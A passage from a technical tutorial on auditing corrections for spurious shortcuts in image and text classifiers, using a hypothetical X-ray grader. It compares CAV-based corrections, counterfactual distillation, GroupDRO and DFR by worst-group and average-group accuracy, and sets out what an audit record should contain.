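where $z_{t,j}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at token $t$ and $d_j$ is the feature's decoder vector. The layers up to this point stay fixed, and the later ones learn the task without the subtracted features. Unlike P-ClArC, which gives every input the same component along the CAV, CAST leaves a token unchanged if none of the artefact features is active there. But it removes every feature with the artefact label, however weak its effect, so a wrong label could remove clinical evidence.

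The researchers tested CAST on 49,832 notes from intensive care patients, about 1,830 of whom died within 30 days of leaving hospital. CAST predicted these deaths better than ordinary fine-tuning of the same language models did. The training and test notes come from the same collection, so this result gives little evidence of how well the correction would work at another hospital.

CAST also estimates how much each remaining feature contributes to a prediction by multiplying the feature's strength by the gradient of the logit along its decoder vector. On 30 held-out notes, these estimates ranked the features in almost the same order as removing them one at a time did (rank correlation 0.976). An auditor can use the estimates to look for artefacts that the corrected model still relies on.

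## Testing the corrected model

A low concept score is weak evidence of a repair if developers measure it along the same direction they used for the correction. RR-ClArC trains a model to have little sensitivity to one CAV, so low sensitivity to that CAV afterwards mostly shows that the training reached its target. The same problem can arise whenever developers use CAVs both to check a model's sensitivity to an artefact and to remove the artefact's influence, as *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* does.

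### How a faulty model can pass the old test

Suppose that the hospital tag adds (1, 0) to the two activations of a layer, but the developers' CAV is (0.6, 0.8), which is only partly aligned with it. Before the correction, the gradient of the "severe" logit is (1, 0.5), so the sensitivity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, and the tag raises the logit by 1. Fine-tuning with the penalty changes the gradient to (0.8, −0.6). The sensitivity falls to 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, but the tag still raises the logit by 0.8. From the score, the developers could conclude that the model no longer relies on the tag, although its reliance has fallen by only a fifth.

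The old CAV also stops measuring the tag if fine-tuning the earlier layers has moved the tag to a new direction.

The auditor should therefore train a new CAV on the corrected model's activations, using films that played no part in the correction. Reusing the old films would carry over their chance patterns, such as tagged patients who were all lying down. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) describes a good way to get fresh examples, which is to generate the same images with and without the artefact. For skin images, this meant superimposing a reflection on clean pictures. In the example above, the average difference within such pairs would be (1, 0), and the sensitivity along it would be 0.8, which shows that the repair failed. However, an added object can cover something else. A green box pasted onto a bird picture may hide the beak, so the difference would include the missing beak. Using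 many pairs reduces this problem.

Pahde and colleagues took a similar precaution when they corrected a skin-cancer model's reliance on band-aids, rulers and skin markers. They measured the model's remaining sensitivity along an estimate of the true concept direction, and also how much of its attribution was on the artefact. The model consistently relied less on the artefacts after correction with a Pattern-CAV than after correction with a classifier's CAV.

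The new test should cover several layers. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced how the influence of a visual cue spreads through a network. They ran each image with and without the cue. At layer $l$, they replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the cue-free image, then measured how much of the cue's effect disappeared:

$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

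Here $z(x)$ is the logit for the original image, $z(x')$ the logit for the cue-free image, and $z_l$ the logit after the replacement. Suppose a film has a "severe" logit of 5 with the tag and 2 without it. If replacing the tag's patch in an early layer gives 2.3, $W_l$ is 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer gives 4.7, $W_l$ is 0.1, because most of the tag's influence has already spread to other positions.

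Wang and Lu conclude that a correction at a fixed late layer may change the output without removing the dependence that built up earlier. Their replacement affects only one region of the image, whereas a CAV can cover the whole layer, so the result doesn't transfer directly to RR-ClArC. Their conclusion is still a good reason to test layers before and after the one the developers corrected.

Even a new CAV can be misaligned, so the main evidence should be the model's behaviour. The auditor can paste the tag into new films and remove it from others, as in the original audit, and measure accuracy on real bias-conflicting examples.

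### Accuracy by group

Ordinary accuracy gives these examples almost no weight when they are rare. Suppose a grader reads only the tag, and its test set has the following make-up:

| Group | Share of films | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untagged, not severe | 49% | 100% |
| Tagged, not severe | 1% | 0% |
| Untagged, severe | 1% | 0% |
| Tagged, severe | 49% | 100% |

Its ordinary accuracy is 98%, but its worst-group accuracy (the lowest for any group) is 0%. Average-group accuracy gives every group the same weight, whatever its size. If $a_g$ is the accuracy in group $g$ and there are $G$ groups, then

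$$\text{average-group} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} a_g$$

For this grader, average-group accuracy is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100)/4 = 50%, no better than guessing.

An auditor needs both the average and the worst-group figure. The average can rise while the worst group declines, and the worst-group figure doesn't measure performance on the other groups. It is also noisier than the average when the worst group is small.

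### A comparison of five corrections

In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April 2026, Delzer and Bender used both measures to compare correction methods under conditions like those of a small medical project. They used five sets of images, two of them medical:

| Images | Task | Spurious concept |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background |
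| Smiling (portraits) | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond (portraits) | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | Breast cancer metastases or none | Colour cast from the hospital |
| Follicles (tissue) | Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Every set except Follicles had two versions. In the symmetric version, the four groups made up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the images, as in the example. In the asymmetric version, they made up 25%, 25%, 49% and 1%, so only one group was rare. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, which left eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. Follicles had 1,507 images and kept its natural imbalance.

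Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on each set, starting from random weights. The symmetric Camelyon17 network reached 99.0% accuracy on the validation images but only 55.3% average-group accuracy on a balanced test set, so validation accuracy alone was misleading.

They then applied five corrections to the same faulty networks: P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), GroupDRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. All the methods except CFKD used the true group labels here. Each cell below gives average-group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The last row is the mean of the nine rows above it.

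| Images | Uncorrected | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
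| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
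| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average-group accuracy in six of the nine rows and came second in two. Its lead over RR-ClArC is much smaller on worst-group accuracy. Few of the corrected models would be fit for use in a hospital. On symmetric Camelyon17, even the best one misclassified almost a third of the images in its worst group.

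#### Why counterfactual knowledge distillation did best

The other methods had to learn from eight images in each rare group. CFKD added images to these groups by generating four altered versions of each training and validation image. Most of the versions in which only the spurious concept had changed belonged to the rare groups. CFKD also needed no group labels.

However, CFKD had an advantage over the others. Delzer and Bender used a network they had trained on balanced data as its teacher, in place of a human expert, so the teacher's judgements passed information from that data to the corrected model. They assume that an expert could judge the images equally well, which is plausible for smiles but less certain for tissue.

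DFR and GroupDRO were both at a disadvantage. The recommended way to use DFR is with images that the network hasn't seen, but here it had to reuse training images, usually 32 in total. The networks usually classified all 32 correctly already, so there was almost no error left to learn from. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network started at 81.6% accuracy on them. GroupDRO normally trains a model from scratch, but here it had to start with a network that had already memorised most of the rare examples.

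Worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17 fell from 42.1% to 36.2% after CFKD. Delzer and Bender couldn't determine why. The generated tissue images looked realistic to them, but nobody knows exactly what a correct counterfactual of a metastasis should look like. CFKD also took the most computing time.

#### Group labels from SpRAy

Developers rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the corrections with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar attribution maps. SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine sets. The table shows average-group accuracy with the true labels, then with SpRAy's.

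| Images | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

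SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost perfect. For the watermark, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. For gender, it produced no usable labels. A network can recognise gender from a beard, make-up, hairstyle or the shape of the chin, so the attribution maps for one gender share no single pattern. With only ten images in a rare group, there may be too few similar maps to form a cluster.

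SpRAy also found unintended patterns. In the portraits, it often grouped people by background colour. In symmetric Camelyon17, a few images with a black bar across them stood out more than the colour cast did. Both findings might help an auditor looking for unknown faults, but they were useless as labels for the concept that needed correcting.

Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They knew which concept they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have got the same labels.

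#### Choosing a model with two validation images

Most of these methods have settings, such as the layer, the type of CAV and the strength of the penalty. Delzer and Bender kept the settings with the highest average-group accuracy on the validation images. With two images in a rare group, the group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points.

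Suppose a search produces 100 models that each classify 30% of a rare group correctly, and the validation set has only two images from that group. If errors are independent, about nine of the models will get both images right by luck (0.3² = 0.09). A model with 80% accuracy on the group has a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong, so the search can easily pick one of the nine bad models over the good one.

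For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy was highest with the projection at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. On Follicles, changing only the type of CAV would have raised P-ClArC's test result from 76.6% to 81.1%. With SpRAy's labels for the watermark, one of the 20 RR-ClArC models with the best validation scores did about as well on the test set as the model chosen with true labels. So the noisy labels had not ruined the correction, but they had caused a worse model to be selected. GroupDRO and DFR had fewer settings to try, so there were fewer chances to pick a model that scored well by luck.

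Having more of the rare films would help most. If a model's true accuracy in a group is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 28 percentage points with two images and 4 with 100. If only a few rare films are available, the developers should try fewer settings and keep some of the films for a final test that plays no part in choosing the settings.

The comparison covers one architecture, two-class tasks and one spurious concept at a time, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would rank in other settings. But it shows that a correction can fail at the selection step even when one of the candidate models is good.

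### Side effects

A model that has stopped using the tag can be expected to lose some ordinary accuracy, because it will make more mistakes on films where the tag happened to give the right answer. In an extreme case from *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added cues, such as a coloured border, each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time. It scored 99.2% on similar pictures, whereas a network that had to rely on the animals alone could reach only about 73%.

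The correction may also have removed something useful, as P-ClArC evidently did with the skin images in Dreyer and colleagues' tests. The auditor can tell the two kinds of loss apart by running both versions of the model on films with the tag painted out. Neither version can use the tag on these films, so if the corrected model does worse than the original, it has probably lost information about the lungs.

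Group accuracies show which groups a correction helps and which it harms. On symmetric Squares, GroupDRO corrected about half of the network's errors on rare images but made the network less accurate on the common groups. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC improved accuracy on the rare groups without reducing it on the common ones.

The auditor should also check every class for which the concept is legitimate. In the tests with timestamps on tench pictures, the average over all classes could have hidden the damage to "digital clock". Suppose the X-ray grader has a second output that flags films with a missing tag. A correction that hides the tag from the later layers would break this output without affecting the accuracy of the grades. *Reactive Model Correction* proposes suppressing a concept only under certain conditions, to spare features that the task needs.

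### When another shortcut takes over

A model that no longer uses the tag may rely more on the portable scanner. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Two spurious concepts, the background and an object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow), each agree with the label in 95% of the training pictures.

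The test measures how far accuracy falls below its normal level when the background is misleading, when the object is misleading, and when both are. GroupDRO can correct for both concepts if it has labels for both. The table shows the results when it had labels for only one.

| Training | Labels for | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
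| GroupDRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| GroupDRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |

With labels for the background only, the drop in accuracy for a misleading object more than doubled. When only the object was misleading, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 69.1%. Worst-group accuracy would not have shown this, because accuracy in the hardest cases, where both concepts were misleading, rose from 28.4% to 39.5%.

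Methods that guess the groups from a model's early mistakes had the same trouble, because the network learned the two cues at different times. After one pass through the training data, its predictions mostly followed the background. After two passes, they followed the background and the object about equally. Guessing the groups after one pass made the final model rely less on the background but more on the object, and guessing them after two passes did the reverse.

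The effect also appeared in ImageNet photographs. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to test pictures raised accuracy on the carton class by 30 points. After training meant to reduce reliance on texture, the watermark raised accuracy by 36 points.

Li and colleagues propose training a separate last layer for each known spurious concept and combining their outputs according to the type of image. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Their method needs no group labels, but developers still have to know which concepts to correct.

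#### Why one group can get worse

Li and colleagues describe the effect as greater reliance on the second cue. Alavi shows that a group can get worse even if that reliance stays the same. In a simplified linear model, each cue has a fixed strength, and a group's margin is

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j$$

where $s_{\text{core}}$ is the strength of the legitimate evidence and the sums cover the spurious cues that are still uncorrected. The model classifies the group correctly if $M$ is above zero.

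Suppose the lungs have a strength of 3, the tag 2 and the portable scanner 4. A severe film with a tag from an ordinary scanner has a margin of 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the model gets it right. If the developers remove only the model's reliance on the tag, the margin becomes 3 − 4 = −1 and the model gets it wrong. Its reliance on the scanner hasn't changed, but the tag no longer offsets that misleading cue. In the worst group, severe films with neither cue, the margin improves from −3 to −1.

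In this model, correcting another cue never makes the worst group worse, but correcting every cue isn't always necessary. If the developers corrected the scanner instead of the tag, the lungs would outweigh the tag by 3 to 2, and the model would classify every group correctly. This is a reason to start with the strongest spurious cue.

Alavi tested the prediction on bird photographs with two spurious cues, the background and a watermark. Correcting the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on photographs where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In the test with cats and dogs, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes went in the predicted direction, so the simple rule seems to work for real networks too.

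Correcting a model can also increase its reliance on other concepts. Wu and colleagues tested a version of DISC that scored the spurious concepts once and kept those scores throughout training. On satellite and skin images, the high-scoring concepts stopped predicting the class, but other concepts could become more strongly correlated with it. On both kinds of image, this version did worse than one that chose its concepts at random. The auditor should therefore repeat all the concept tests after each correction, including those for concepts the model previously ignored.

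An editing test that counts changed predictions can miss spurious cues when there are several redundant ones. Alavi trained networks with eight redundant cues, then changed one cue at a time. The other seven usually kept the prediction the same, so this kind of test found no spurious cue in three of five runs. A test that measured changes in the logit found all eight.

### The audit record

The record should let another auditor repeat the tests and see what the correction cost. For the X-ray grader, it would include:

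- the exact version of the model, its intended use, the source of its films, and the list of concepts that should and shouldn't matter, as written before the first score
- the concept sets, layers and types of CAV, and the scores before and after the correction, with those of random CAVs and a note of which CAV the developers used for the correction
- the correction method, the number of settings tried, the rule for choosing among them, and the number of validation films in each group
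- the results of adding and removing each concept, both as changed grades and as changes in the logit
- accuracy for each class on films without the spurious concepts
- the tests that failed, the tests that nobody ran, and the changes that call for a new audit, such as a new hospital or scanner.

Someone should also inspect a random sample of the edited films, because an edit that damages the lungs makes the film's label wrong. In Alavi's bird experiment, correcting only the background gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%, but this fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits swapped the bird and kept its label. If a sample of 50 contains no bad edits, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

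Alavi recommends reporting every group, not just the worst one. The number of groups grows quickly, since seven concepts already make 128 combinations for each class. Many of these will have few real films, and the auditor may need edited ones to fill them. A made-up record for severe films, after a correction for the tag alone, might include this table:

| Severe films | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
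|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, portable scanner | 400 | 98% | 96% |
| Tag, ordinary scanner | 100 | 90% | 78% |
| No tag, portable scanner | 100 | 70% | 93% |
| No tag, ordinary scanner | 50 | 36% | 70% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 36% to 70%. But a hospital that tags all its films and rarely uses a portable scanner would miss severe cases more often with the corrected model than with the old one.
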